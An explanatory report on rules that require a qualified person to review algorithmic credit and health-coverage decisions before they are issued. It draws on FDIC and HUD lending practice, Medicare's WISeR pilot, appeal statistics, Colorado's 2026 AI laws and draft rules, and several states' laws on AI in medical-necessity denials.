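# Mandatory human review before algorithmic decisions are issued in credit and healthcare

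## What is a mandatory human review trigger?

A mandatory human review trigger is a condition, written in advance, under which a qualified person must examine a case and approve an outcome before an algorithm's proposed decision can be issued. Lenders, health insurers and hospitals write these conditions because software now does much of the sorting that loan officers and nurses used to do alone. A bank might let a model decide most loan applications but send those close to the approval cutoff to a credit officer. An insurer might let software approve requests for treatment but require a physician to review and approve any refusal.

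Insurers already treat approvals and denials differently when considering AI. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a 2025 National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey of 93 insurance companies. Among companies selling individual major medical policies, 68 percent used or were exploring AI to approve requests for treatment, and 12 percent used or were exploring it to deny them. These figures combine companies that used AI with those only exploring it, so they don't measure how many denials software now produces.

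### From a loan application to a decision

Suppose someone asks a bank for a personal loan of $12,000. The bank first assembles a file. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for examiners of credit card lending, lists the usual contents: the signed application, the borrower's verified identity, and evidence of financial capacity, which may include a credit bureau report or score. Banks process personal loan applications in much the same way as credit card applications.

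A scoring model then turns the file into a number. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of the same manual dated March 2007, describes a common form in which each answer on the application, such as length of employment or income, earns points, and the score is their sum. The score ranks applicants but does not by itself give their chance of default. To estimate that chance, the bank has to compare scores with its own repayment records, a step called calibration, and the correction can be large. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart predicts that one borrower in 20 at a given score will go bad, but five in 20 of the bank's borrowers at that score do.

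The bank then applies a cutoff, the score below which it will not lend. The cutoff is a business choice, not a model output, and management sets it by weighing the revenue from more approvals against the losses from more bad loans. If the cutoff is 640 and the applicant scores 628, the proposed outcome is a denial, but it has not taken effect and nobody has told the applicant. Issuance is the moment when a decision takes effect or reaches the applicant, patient or provider. In this example, that is when the bank sends the letter. US credit law calls a denial, or an unfavourable change of credit terms, an adverse action and requires notice of it.

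A trigger can stop this sequence at several points. Before scoring, it can flag a file whose stated income does not match the pay records. After scoring, it can flag the 628 because that score is close to the cutoff. Once the system has proposed a denial, the trigger can flag the file for that reason alone. In each case the bank sends the file to a person instead of letting the model decide, which is called referral, or deferral in machine learning papers. Pre-decision review is review that a person must complete before the decision is issued. After the letter has gone out, only post-hoc review is possible, through an appeal, a request for reconsideration or an audit.

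A US mortgage program distinguishes between a score, a recommendation and a decision, which writers on the subject often conflate. *TOTAL Scorecard*, from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), describes an algorithm that HUD built to evaluate applicants for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The algorithm scores credit history and application data, and underwriting software passes the result to the lender as a recommendation, either "Accept" or "Refer". The lender then makes the decision, and may not accept or deny a mortgage solely on the algorithm's assessment. HUD's rule on access to the scorecard, published in the Federal Register, also leaves lenders solely responsible for the underwriting decision. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the model's output.

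### From a treatment request to a letter

Prior authorization is the approval that a doctor must get from a patient's insurer before giving certain treatments. It is one form of utilization review, the insurer's check that a service is medically necessary. Harvard Health's *Prior authorization* cites a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association in which most practices completed over 40 requests per doctor each week, which took about 12 hours of physician and staff time.

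In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI and clinical staff to process providers' requests for approval of certain services. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), written for those companies by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), sets out each step. When a surgeon requests approval to implant a nerve stimulator, for example, the company first checks that the service is on the pilot's list, that the provider practises in the right state and that the patient's Medicare number is valid. It then compares the medical records with Medicare's coverage criteria.

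Software may express that comparison as a score, although little is known about the systems the companies use, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the program's records (EFF, 2026). A hypothetical system might estimate the chance that a file meets the criteria and approve at 0.90 or above. If the surgeon's request scores 0.55, the proposed outcome is a refusal, which CMS calls a non-affirmation. The company must then stop and have its clinicians or clinical reviewers conduct a medical review and confirm that the request fails the criteria before it issues the refusal. It normally sends the letter within three days of the request's arrival, or two if delay could endanger the patient. The letter must explain the refusal in detail and tell the surgeon how to resubmit or ask to speak with a clinician. Insurers elsewhere use the term adverse determination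 for a decision to deny, reduce or end coverage, usually because they judge the care not medically necessary.

The same arrangement works without software. Kaiser Permanente's *Prior authorization reviews* describes clinical specialists who can approve a request themselves but must forward what they cannot approve to a physician, pharmacist or licensed psychiatrist. The insurer issues a written notice only if that second reviewer also says no. Kaiser Permanente tells doctors that this second review is not an appeal. An appeal takes place after the notice is issued.

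### Four kinds of trigger

An outcome trigger depends only on what the system proposes to do. For example, WISeR requires a clinician to review every refusal. HUD's scorecard has a similar effect in credit because it has no "deny" output. Its less favourable classification, "Refer", sends the loan to a human underwriter, while loans classified as "Accept" normally skip manual underwriting. Outcome triggers are easy to state and audit, but they depend heavily on how outcomes are labelled. If a WISeR request lacks a valid Medicare number, the company dismisses it instead of refusing it, and nobody reviews it for medical necessity. There are good reasons for this, but the doctor still ends up without an approval, and no clinician has looked at the request. A company could therefore avoid clinician review without breaking the rule by interpreting "dismissal" more broadly.

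Case triggers depend on features of the individual file. Some banks give additional judgmental review to applicants whose scores fall within a set range, generally called a review band, or a cut-off band by the FDIC. Others use two scores with a cutoff for each, which creates a grey area of applicants who pass one and fail the other. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) required manual underwriting if the borrower's credit score was below 620 and debts took more than 43 percent of income. If the scorecard returned "Accept" for such a loan, the lender had to downgrade it by hand.

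In health, a case trigger might catch a request in which the scan report and the surgeon's note name different vertebrae. It might also catch one for a 30-year-old who has Medicare because of a disability, if the model was trained mostly on data from patients over 65. WISeR includes a modest real example. When a provider asks for an expedited review, the company must consult a clinician before concluding that waiting would endanger the patient.

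HUD's review triggers guard against wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials. In *FHA INFO 19-07* (2019), HUD said that removing one scorecard rule in August 2016 had contributed to a significant increase in the higher-risk loans it insured. To protect its insurance fund, it updated the scorecard from March 2019 so that certain mortgages, particularly those with several risk factors at once, could be flagged for manual underwriting.

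A population trigger depends on a pattern across a group of cases, which no single file would reveal. Suppose a lender's model has processed a week of applications, but the decision letters have not been sent. The model would approve 360 of 600 applicants from one group (60 percent) and 168 of 400 from another (42 percent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. If the lender's policy sets a floor of 0.80, the lender holds the proposed denials until someone has looked for the cause of the gap. A health insurer could do the same with approval rates for one procedure among patients with and without disabilities. A low ratio does not prove that any particular denial is wrong, so the reviewer's task is harder to define than it is for a file with a missing page.

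An event trigger requires human review when the system or its surroundings change. For example, a lender may install a new version of its scorecard, or its applicants may stop resembling the people whose records were used to build the model, which is known as drift. The FDIC expects banks to re-examine the evidence for a model after a material change, and mentions the population stability index, a statistic that compares current applicants with the development sample. A bank could go further and send every proposed denial to a credit officer until the new version has passed its checks.

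In healthcare, the vendor Innovaccer took a different course before the WISeR launch. About a month before the start date, it told CMS that its software was not fully functional or fully tested, according to records that the EFF obtained. It said it would approve all requests automatically until the software was ready. This protected patients from untested refusals but gave up the check that the program existed to perform. An event trigger would have sent the requests to clinicians instead, which would have required more staff time and probably caused delays.

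### What an institution can know before issuance

No institution can use the ideal trigger, which would send every mistaken denial to review, because nobody knows on the day of the decision which denials are mistakes. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by the likelihood of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. A lender may therefore wait up to two years to learn whether the model was right about an approved borrower, and it never learns this about rejected applicants because they never get the loan. The FDIC describes how modellers fill this gap by assuming how rejected applicants would have performed, a procedure called reject inference.

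It is similarly hard to tell whether a refused treatment was needed. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports on a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that volumes of the targeted services were down about 20 percent in the WISeR states relative to others. The researchers used 310 million patient records but could not tell whether the missing procedures were wasteful or legitimate care. A reviewer can examine a chart more closely than a national dataset allows, but only after the trigger has sent the case for review.

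A workable trigger uses proxies that a computer can evaluate before the decision is issued, such as distance from the cutoff, an empty field, a ratio of approval rates, or a version number. Each proxy will miss some decisions that need review. For example, if a credit bureau has attached someone else's unpaid debts to an applicant's report, the score may fall far below the cutoff and outside any review band, so the denial will look straightforward. Population triggers, which rely on measures such as the ratio of approval rates, also require the institution to hold proposed outcomes in a batch until someone can compute the ratio. Otherwise, it has to use last month's ratio to decide whether to hold this month's letters.

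WISeR's exemption program uses a rule that anyone with the records can compute in advance, but it measures the wrong thing. As National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) explains, providers skip review if they reach a 90 percent approval rate on at least 10 requests. That rate measures how often the program agreed with the provider, so a provider can lose the exemption because the program wrongly refused good requests. In early data from Texas, 62 percent of requests were initially approved.

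A trigger also differs from an ad hoc judgment by a reviewer or a system because it can be computed in advance. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which deals with software agents in general, distinguishes checkpoints that a specification attaches to predefined actions from reviews that the controlling software starts at run time when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. An institution may well want both, but only a condition fixed beforehand lets an auditor determine from an old file whether a person should have reviewed it.

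### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Institutions often describe their safeguards as having a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that developers offer this phrase as reassurance with too little examination of what the oversight consists of. The objection is fair, because the phrase covers both a bank where an officer samples one approval in 200 and a bank where an officer reads every denial.

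The phrase also doesn't specify who the human reviewer is. HUD requires an underwriter from its Direct Endorsement program. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician or clinical reviewer, but that reviewer acts for a company that can earn a payment for each qualifying refusal. CMS audits the companies and withholds or takes back payment when an appeal succeeds, which weakens the incentive to refuse but doesn't remove it.

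The reviewer's power is the hardest of these matters to judge from an organisation chart. The FDIC told examiners to expect "considerable caution" in the use of overrides, reasoning that a high volume of them amounts to having no cutoff. That is sound advice for measuring a model's performance, but a credit officer working under it may conclude that agreeing with the score is the safe course. By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the related point that someone can be a formal part of every decision, rubber-stamp each one, and provide no meaningful oversight.

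Reviewers need time as much as they need authority. The EFF found that two WISeR companies refused a combined total of more than 20,000 requests in the program's first three months, or over 200 a day. Whether clinicians examined those requests or merely signed them depends on how many clinicians there were and how long each spent, and a rule that only requires human review specifies neither. Hurried reviewers are also probably prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore asks what must be true of the human reviewer for the safeguard to be real.

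A written trigger can settle much of this in a few lines. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, calls for organisations to specify how overseers decide, what they record, and whether they intervene in real time, on a schedule or when a condition arises. For the bank with a cutoff of 640, the text might read: "Hold any proposed denial with a score from 620 to 639. A credit officer with authority to approve the loan must read the full file and record a decision, with reasons, before any letter goes out." Under that policy, a credit officer would review the applicant who scored 628 but not one who scored 600, even if the 600 reflects someone else's debts.

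## What changes when review comes before the outcome rather than after it?

Under the sample policy, the applicant who scored 600 because of someone else's debts gets a denial letter without anyone at the bank having read the file, and will probably have to start any review that could correct the mistake. The main practical difference between pre-decision and post-hoc review is who has to act first. The institution has to identify the case and pay someone to examine it if review comes before the decision is issued, whereas afterward the person it refused usually has to notice the error, ask for a review and explain what went wrong. An institution can audit its issued decisions without being asked, but audits usually cover a sample and come too late for many of the people in it.

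### Which cases get a second look

Most people don't appeal a refusal. In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, denied about 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, according to KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded in full or in part. Some patients who didn't appeal presumably accepted the refusal or found another treatment, while others may not have known they could appeal or may have been too ill to try.

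Appeals also expose only wrongful denials. A borrower who gets a loan she can't repay has no reason to challenge the approval when it arrives, and a patient approved for a needless operation is unlikely to complain to the insurer. Review before the decision has the same weakness if only denials trigger it, but an institution can also require it for doubtful approvals, as HUD did with its mortgage scorecard.

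### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

In the KFF figures, the success rate of about 80 percent applies only to denials that were appealed. Out of 1,000 denials at the 2024 rates, patients and doctors would appeal 115 and win about 93. Those results don't show how many of the other 885 denials were wrong.

Let *a* be the share of denials appealed, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that were mistakes. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every failed one upholds a correct denial, the error rate for all denials is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*. With the 2024 figures, this is 0.093 + 0.885*u*. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9 percent, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98 percent, if every one was wrong. It equals the reversal rate, *r*, only if unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones.

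The reversal rate on appeal is unlikely to match the error rate across all denials, because people choose which denials to appeal. A doctor with little time will probably contest the refusals that look easiest to overturn, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. If the doctor left a scan out of the request and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both times.

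A random sample gives a better estimate. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same rate held in 2024, only about 4 percent of unappealed denials would have been mistakes. The two sources cover different years and define a mistake differently, so that figure is only an illustration. Still, 13 percent of 4.1 million denials would be more than 500,000 refusals of care that Medicare covers.

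These appeal figures also can't show how well pre-decision review works, because they include only some of the mistakes that reviewers missed. Federal rules already require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a Medicare Advantage insurer's medical-necessity denials before the insurer issues them, so someone had presumably examined many of the overturned denials in advance. When a reviewer stops a mistaken denial, the insurer records an approval, and the case never appears in the appeal statistics.

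### Delay, cost and what the reviewer knows

Pre-decision review delays every case that triggers it, including those the software got right. Post-hoc review causes no initial delay, but a refusal stays in force until the review is finished. A patient who wins an appeal regains coverage but may have become sicker while waiting. A borrower who wins after a month may find that the seller has accepted another offer.

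An institution can reduce this harm by suspending the outcome during the review, which lawyers call a stay. A stay works well when a decision takes away something a person already has. For example, a bank can leave an account open, or an insurer can keep paying for a nursing home. A stay does much less for a new applicant, because suspending a denial doesn't provide the loan. Post-hoc review can therefore shorten the harm of wrongly refusing a new loan or treatment, but it can't prevent it.

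Reviewing every denial in advance takes more time than reviewing only appeals, though perhaps the difference is smaller than the number of cases suggests. Suppose an insurer proposes 10,000 denials a month and a clinician needs ten minutes to review each, or about 1,670 hours in all. If the insurer instead waits for appeals and receives them at the 2024 rate, it has 1,150 cases. Each might take an hour, because an appeal brings new records and needs a reasoned reply, for a total of 1,150 hours. These review times are invented. An insurer that reviews denials in advance will also still receive some appeals, which would add to the first total, but the second total leaves out the hours that patients and doctors spend preparing their appeals.

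Review after a decision is issued has a clear advantage because the reviewer can hear from the person affected. A credit officer who reads the file beforehand may see nothing wrong with a list of unpaid debts. The applicant would know that the debts belong to someone else, but learns that they mattered only when the denial arrives with its reasons. A lender could ask applicants to check their data before it decides, but that takes time and most would have nothing to correct.

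### A clinician's approval before a health denial

Colorado enacted one law of each kind in 2026. The governor signed HB26-1139, *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, on 2 June, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Several other states also have laws on AI in health insurance. The Colorado law's central provision bars insurers from relying solely on an AI system's output to issue a denial based even partly on medical necessity. A licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues must review and approve the denial. Someone must also review the plan's terms of coverage.

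This is an outcome trigger, so the patient doesn't have to do anything to set it off. Software may still speed up approvals. The act doesn't require a clinician to approve refusals unrelated to medical necessity, such as those based only on lapsed coverage, so it leaves the same kind of gap as WISeR's rule on dismissals.

The word "solely" is also open to dispute. If an employee without a clinical licence checks the software's proposed refusal against a list before the letter goes out, the insurer might claim that the denial no longer rests solely on the software and that no clinician has to approve it. The act's declaration of purpose supports a stricter reading, because it describes a ban on adverse coverage determinations by automated systems without qualified human review. Legislators probably intended the stricter reading, but the operative sentence could have expressed it more clearly.

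The act sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't define what a reviewer must read, so a clinician's cursory approval might be hard to challenge on the wording alone. Other provisions give regulators some help. Insurers must ensure that their AI systems use the individual's clinical information and don't rely solely on group data. They must keep audit logs and tell the state where in the process they use AI, what qualifications their reviewers have, and whether a human must approve an adverse determination. They don't have to report how often reviewers disagree with the software, though that would be more informative.

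### A borrower's right to review after a denial

Colorado's other act, SB 26-189, became law in May 2026 and replaced a broader 2024 AI act. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a decision about a person in lending, insurance, housing, employment and several other areas. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a company must describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision, such as a denied loan. The person may then ask to see and correct the data, and may request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable.

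Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt. These normally include health insurers and hospitals, so HB26-1139 will govern most AI-assisted medical-necessity denials, and SB 26-189 will matter more to borrowers.

Under SB 26-189, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider relevant and available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. HB26-1139 has no equivalent list. Colorado has therefore attached its more detailed standard to a review that a borrower must request. If borrowers behave like Medicare Advantage patients, most of those refused credit will never request it.

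### How the August draft would have worked

Colorado's Department of Law, the attorney general's office, was responsible for setting the details of the review right. Rule 7.7 of its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, filed on 11 August 2026, set out how a review would proceed. The reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or, whenever feasible, that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not influence the result, and the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision-making technology could not be used to assist in the review.

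The reviewer would first work out what kind of review could change the outcome. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease because software predicts that she won't pay. The data include violations of her rental agreement, but not the findings that cleared her of some of them. Running the software again would be pointless because it would still lack those findings, so the reviewer must consider the evidence the tenant sends.

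A company could refuse a review only if it proved with specific evidence that the review was not commercially reasonable. The relevant factors included the size and reversibility of the harm, the company's size, the marginal cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. If the outcome was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing, the draft presumed that review was reasonable. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result.

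The draft's store-credit example requires much less of the reviewer. A shopper applies for a store card at the checkout and is denied. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and upholds the denial without examining the underlying evidence. This review takes little effort, but it seems inconsistent with a statute that requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. It also would not help the applicant whose record includes someone else's debts, because the reviewer would confirm that the software worked properly without noticing that its data was wrong.

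That applicant would do better to use the separate right to correct data. Under the draft, a lender that corrected the record would have to repeat the decision process with the new data if the applicant asked, and send the applicant the result. The applicant would first have to identify the error and choose the right request.

The draft would give the company 10 days to acknowledge a request for human review and 45 days from receiving it to complete the review and reply with reasons specific to the evidence. Since the original disclosure could take 30 days, a borrower who requested review the day it arrived could still wait 75 days in total for an answer. The draft also required the company to pause the decision during the review "where possible", which would help someone facing an account closure more than someone refused a card.

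For each review, the company would also have to record who the reviewer was, what authority and training they had, when the review took place, what evidence they had, and whether they changed the outcome and why. An auditor could use the timestamps and written reasons to look for rubber-stamping. These records would be just as useful when review comes before the decision.

### What lenders objected to

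The fullest objections from lenders came from the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), the main US trade association for consumer credit, in a letter of 4 September 2026 titled *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules*. It objected mainly to the timing. A shopper who applies for credit at a store counter gets a decision in seconds, and some applications go to several lenders at once. AFSA argued that a business can't hold such a transaction open for up to 45 days. It also asked what should happen if a reviewer decides, after the deal has closed, that the borrower deserved a better offer.

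The argument is much stronger against mandatory pre-decision review than against Colorado's draft rule, which gave shoppers a right to request review after a denial and did not require a reviewer at the point of sale. AFSA itself asked the department to confirm that a lender could comply by offering reconsideration afterwards. The question about closed deals is harder to answer. A lender that had refused a card could offer one after the review, but it could not easily replace a car loan that the buyer had since taken from a competitor. The draft rule didn't explain what remedy, if any, the borrower would then have.

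AFSA argued persuasively that a stay works poorly when a consumer is refused credit for something they need to buy promptly. This is a reason to drop the stay, but it is also a reason to get the first decision right.

Many lenders already reconsider credit decisions on request, and AFSA wanted those processes to satisfy the new right, along with existing complaint and dispute procedures and business records. It also opposed requiring a separate reporting line for reviewers, and asked the department to allow software that only gathers and organises evidence. The software request seems reasonable, since reviewers who have to search for documents have less time to read them.

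AFSA reported one member's estimate that compliance work for a single narrow area would take four to six months and cost over $200,000, for 10 to 15 decisions a year, or at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. However, the estimate was for employment decisions rather than loans, and it covered setting up a system rather than reviewing each additional case. A lender that handles thousands of applications would spread the set-up cost over many more decisions. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Such an analysis would have been a better basis than one company's estimate for judging whether review is commercially reasonable.

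AFSA also objected to how easily a borrower could establish that data were wrong. The draft accepted a consumer's assertion of an error as sufficient if the lender had obtained the data from someone else and had no documents supporting their accuracy. Lenders generally rely on credit bureaus without holding the underlying records, so AFSA feared that a borrower could erase a genuine bankruptcy by denying it. It preferred the existing federal dispute process, which involves an investigation. This is a fair objection to treating the borrower's word as conclusive, but an applicant whose file lists someone else's debts would have to wait for that investigation before getting a new decision.

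One of AFSA's requests could have removed many credit denials from the act. AFSA wanted the department to recognise a documented, consistently applied rule, such as a minimum credit score, as an independent factor that can show the technology did not materially influence a decision. A lender with a fixed cutoff of 640 might then argue that it denied an applicant who scored 600 because of its own rule, not the scoring model. But the lender can't apply the rule until a model produces the score, so the distinction seems artificial when the score comes from the lender's own automated system.

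AFSA also claimed in its letter that human discretion can make lending less fair, and it disputed the draft's suggestion that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. AFSA was right on the second point. A reviewer may reverse a decision because the software failed or because the reviewer made a mistake, and a careful reviewer may uphold a correct denial. The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's care, just as it is a poor measure of all denials.

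### The consumer side

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, responded to part of the argument for existing processes in a comment filed on 24 October. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill argued that a right to review must let people identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it, and that an invitation to appeal is not enough. Thornhill proposed specific reasons for each decision, a usable form of reconsideration, and records of what reviewers considered. A lender's existing reconsideration desk could meet that standard only if its letters and files contained enough detail, and a form letter inviting the borrower to call would not meet it.

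The privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging stronger rules, and its counsel Kara Williams testified at the public hearing on 26 October. At the same stage, business groups raised concerns about conflicts with existing laws and the short time before the start date, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

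### What Colorado adopted

The department adopted rules after the hearing, but they differed from the August text. It had received more than sixty comments by early September and issued a revised draft on 6 October. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that the revision changed the standards for reviewers and the structure of consumers' rights. The August version of Rule 7.7 is therefore a guide to what the department was trying to achieve, but a lender's duties come from the adopted rules.

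Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules were adopted in the second half of November. The department then asked the attorney general for a formal opinion, after which the rules go to the secretary of state and become final 20 days after publication. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, despite AFSA's argument that sending a delinquent account to collections was not a lending decision. The rules also specify when a company can decline a request for human review, which should make the commercial-reasonableness test more predictable.

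A lender can't avoid the act by having an employee look at the model's output before issuing a decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that, under the adopted rules, an output may materially influence a decision even if the person responsible for it reviews the output. A bank that has a credit officer approve every denial may therefore still owe the borrower another review on request. AFSA had questioned what another reviewer could add when people had already examined the same information. The best answer is that the borrower may supply information the earlier reviewers didn't have.

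It is uncertain when the state will be able to enforce any of this. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged Colorado's law in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case in April 2026. Four months earlier, Executive Order 14365 had directed the department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force as part of a federal effort against state AI laws. A court order of 27 April gives xAI 28 days after the rules are adopted to seek an injunction. It also bars the attorney general from taking enforcement action over violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. The order leaves SB 26-189 in place and doesn't cover HB26-1139, which requires a clinician's approval before a health denial.

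## Which health coverage denials must a clinician approve first?

Colorado's rule on medical-necessity denials resembles others across US health insurance law. An insurer may let software approve a request for treatment, but a clinician must act before the insurer refuses one as medically unnecessary. The difference makes sense because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave the patient without the treatment. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen states with rules on AI in coverage or utilization decisions, seven of which passed new ones in 2026. The laws differ on what the clinician must do, and therefore on whether a doctor can comply by glancing at the software's recommendation and agreeing with it.

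### Medicare Advantage

Section 422.566(d) of the federal Medicare regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets the rule for Medicare Advantage. If an insurer expects after its initial review to deny coverage fully or partly on medical-necessity grounds, a "physician or other appropriate health care professional with sufficient medical and other expertise" must review the decision before the insurer issues it. The reviewer must have a current, unrestricted licence and know Medicare's coverage criteria. The section doesn't mention software, so the duty is the same whether a nurse, a checklist or a machine-learning model did the initial review.

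Section 422.101(c) of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists what an insurer must base a coverage decision on, including Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, applies this list to software. An algorithm may assist with a decision, but an insurer breaks the rule if it lets the algorithm decide from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records.

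Suppose software predicts that a patient recovering from a hip fracture will need 17 days in a nursing home. Under the memo, the insurer can't end her coverage on day 17 just because the software predicted it. Someone must first reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care. Families accused UnitedHealth of ending coverage based on such predictions from a tool called nH Predict. An insurer also can't rely on an algorithm alone to deny a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay.

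The memo also restricts the model. Where Medicare's criteria are incomplete, an insurer may add its own if it publishes them with the supporting evidence. Software may not apply unpublished criteria or change the published ones over time. A model that had learned from past denials to refuse coverage to a certain kind of patient would therefore break the rules even if a physician signed every refusal, though outsiders would have trouble proving it.

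CMS's final rule for 2026 omitted a proposed ban on discrimination by insurers that use AI, Patil and Graham (2025) report in *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. The rule for 2027 rolled back certain health equity requirements, including some on utilization management, according to AAMC's *CMS Releases CY27 MA and Part D Policy and Technical Changes*. Ziegler (2026) argues in *AI-Generated Denials* that the government must demand more information from Medicare Advantage insurers. That would help because neither section requires an insurer to report how long its reviews take or how often its reviewers disagree with the software.

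### What the state laws require

The states have at least four different rules for which denials a clinician must approve first. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes the three older laws in the table, and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the four newer ones.

| Law | Date | Requirement for a medical-necessity denial |
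|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 77 | Enacted 2025 | AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Iowa HF 2635 | Effective 1 July 2026 | AI can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request; a qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the denial |
| Texas SB 815 | Enacted 2025 | An automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" |
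| Arizona HB 2175 | Enacted 2025 | The medical director individually reviews the denial and exercises independent medical judgment |
| Utah SB 319 | Effective 1 January 2027 | The reviewer exercises independent medical judgment and can't rely solely on "recommendations from any other source" |
| Georgia SB 444 | Effective 1 January 2027 | A person conducts a utilization review in which a clinical peer participates, and AI can't supersede the peer's judgment |
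| Washington SB 5395 | Effective 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may deny, after reviewing three kinds of information about the patient |

A clinical peer is generally someone in the same specialty as the requesting clinician, or a similar one. Nebraska and Iowa have sole-basis rules, which allow an algorithm to contribute to a denial but not to be the only basis for it.

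Alabama's SB 63, effective 1 October 2026, requires that determinations "always be made by a licensed physician or other healthcare professional", as Mondaq (2026) quotes it. That person must evaluate any AI recommendation in light of the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's advice. Maryland relies more on reporting. Its insurers must tell the insurance commissioner every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, and since June 2026 the commissioner has had specific authority to investigate significant increases in denials.

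### A physician who agrees after a brief look

Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to cover a spinal fusion. The insurer's software recommends a denial because it finds no record of physical therapy, although the therapy notes are on page 40 of the file. A licensed orthopaedic surgeon who works for the insurer reads the software's two-line summary and agrees with it within a minute.

In Nebraska, the insurer could argue that the denial had two grounds, the software's recommendation and the physician's opinion. The patient could reply that the physician had no reasons of his own, so the recommendation was the sole basis. The insurer would probably win unless its records showed that the physician had looked only at the recommendation. Iowa also requires that a qualified reviewer or clinical peer make the denial, and that the insurer explain its reasons and criteria in writing and attest to the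 reviewer's qualifications. The insurer could meet all of these conditions after a one-minute review, although the written explanation would at least show the requesting surgeon what the insurer had missed.

Texas has the strictest wording. "Wholly" already covers a system that denies requests without human involvement, so "partly" must cover something more, most obviously a recommendation that a physician adopts. Even a physician who read the whole file might then break the law by giving weight to the recommendation. An insurer would argue that a system that only recommends doesn't "make" a determination. But the law separately permits automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection, which suggests that legislators meant to keep them out of judgments about medical need. The one-minute denial is therefore at serious risk of being illegal in Texas, though a court could accept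 the insurer's reading.

The denial would also break the rules in Arizona and Utah if the physician just adopted the software's answer, because he would not have exercised independent medical judgment. That would be hard to prove. He could say he compared the summary with his own experience, and nobody can check what he was thinking. Arizona's requirement of individual review does at least rule out signing denials in batches, the practice patients alleged in lawsuits over Cigna's PxDx system.

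Georgia's law would probably allow the denial, because a clinical peer participated and agreed with the software, so the software didn't supersede the peer's judgment. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes the law as requiring a licensed provider's review and approval, which is stricter than requiring participation, but the physician in this example also approved the denial.

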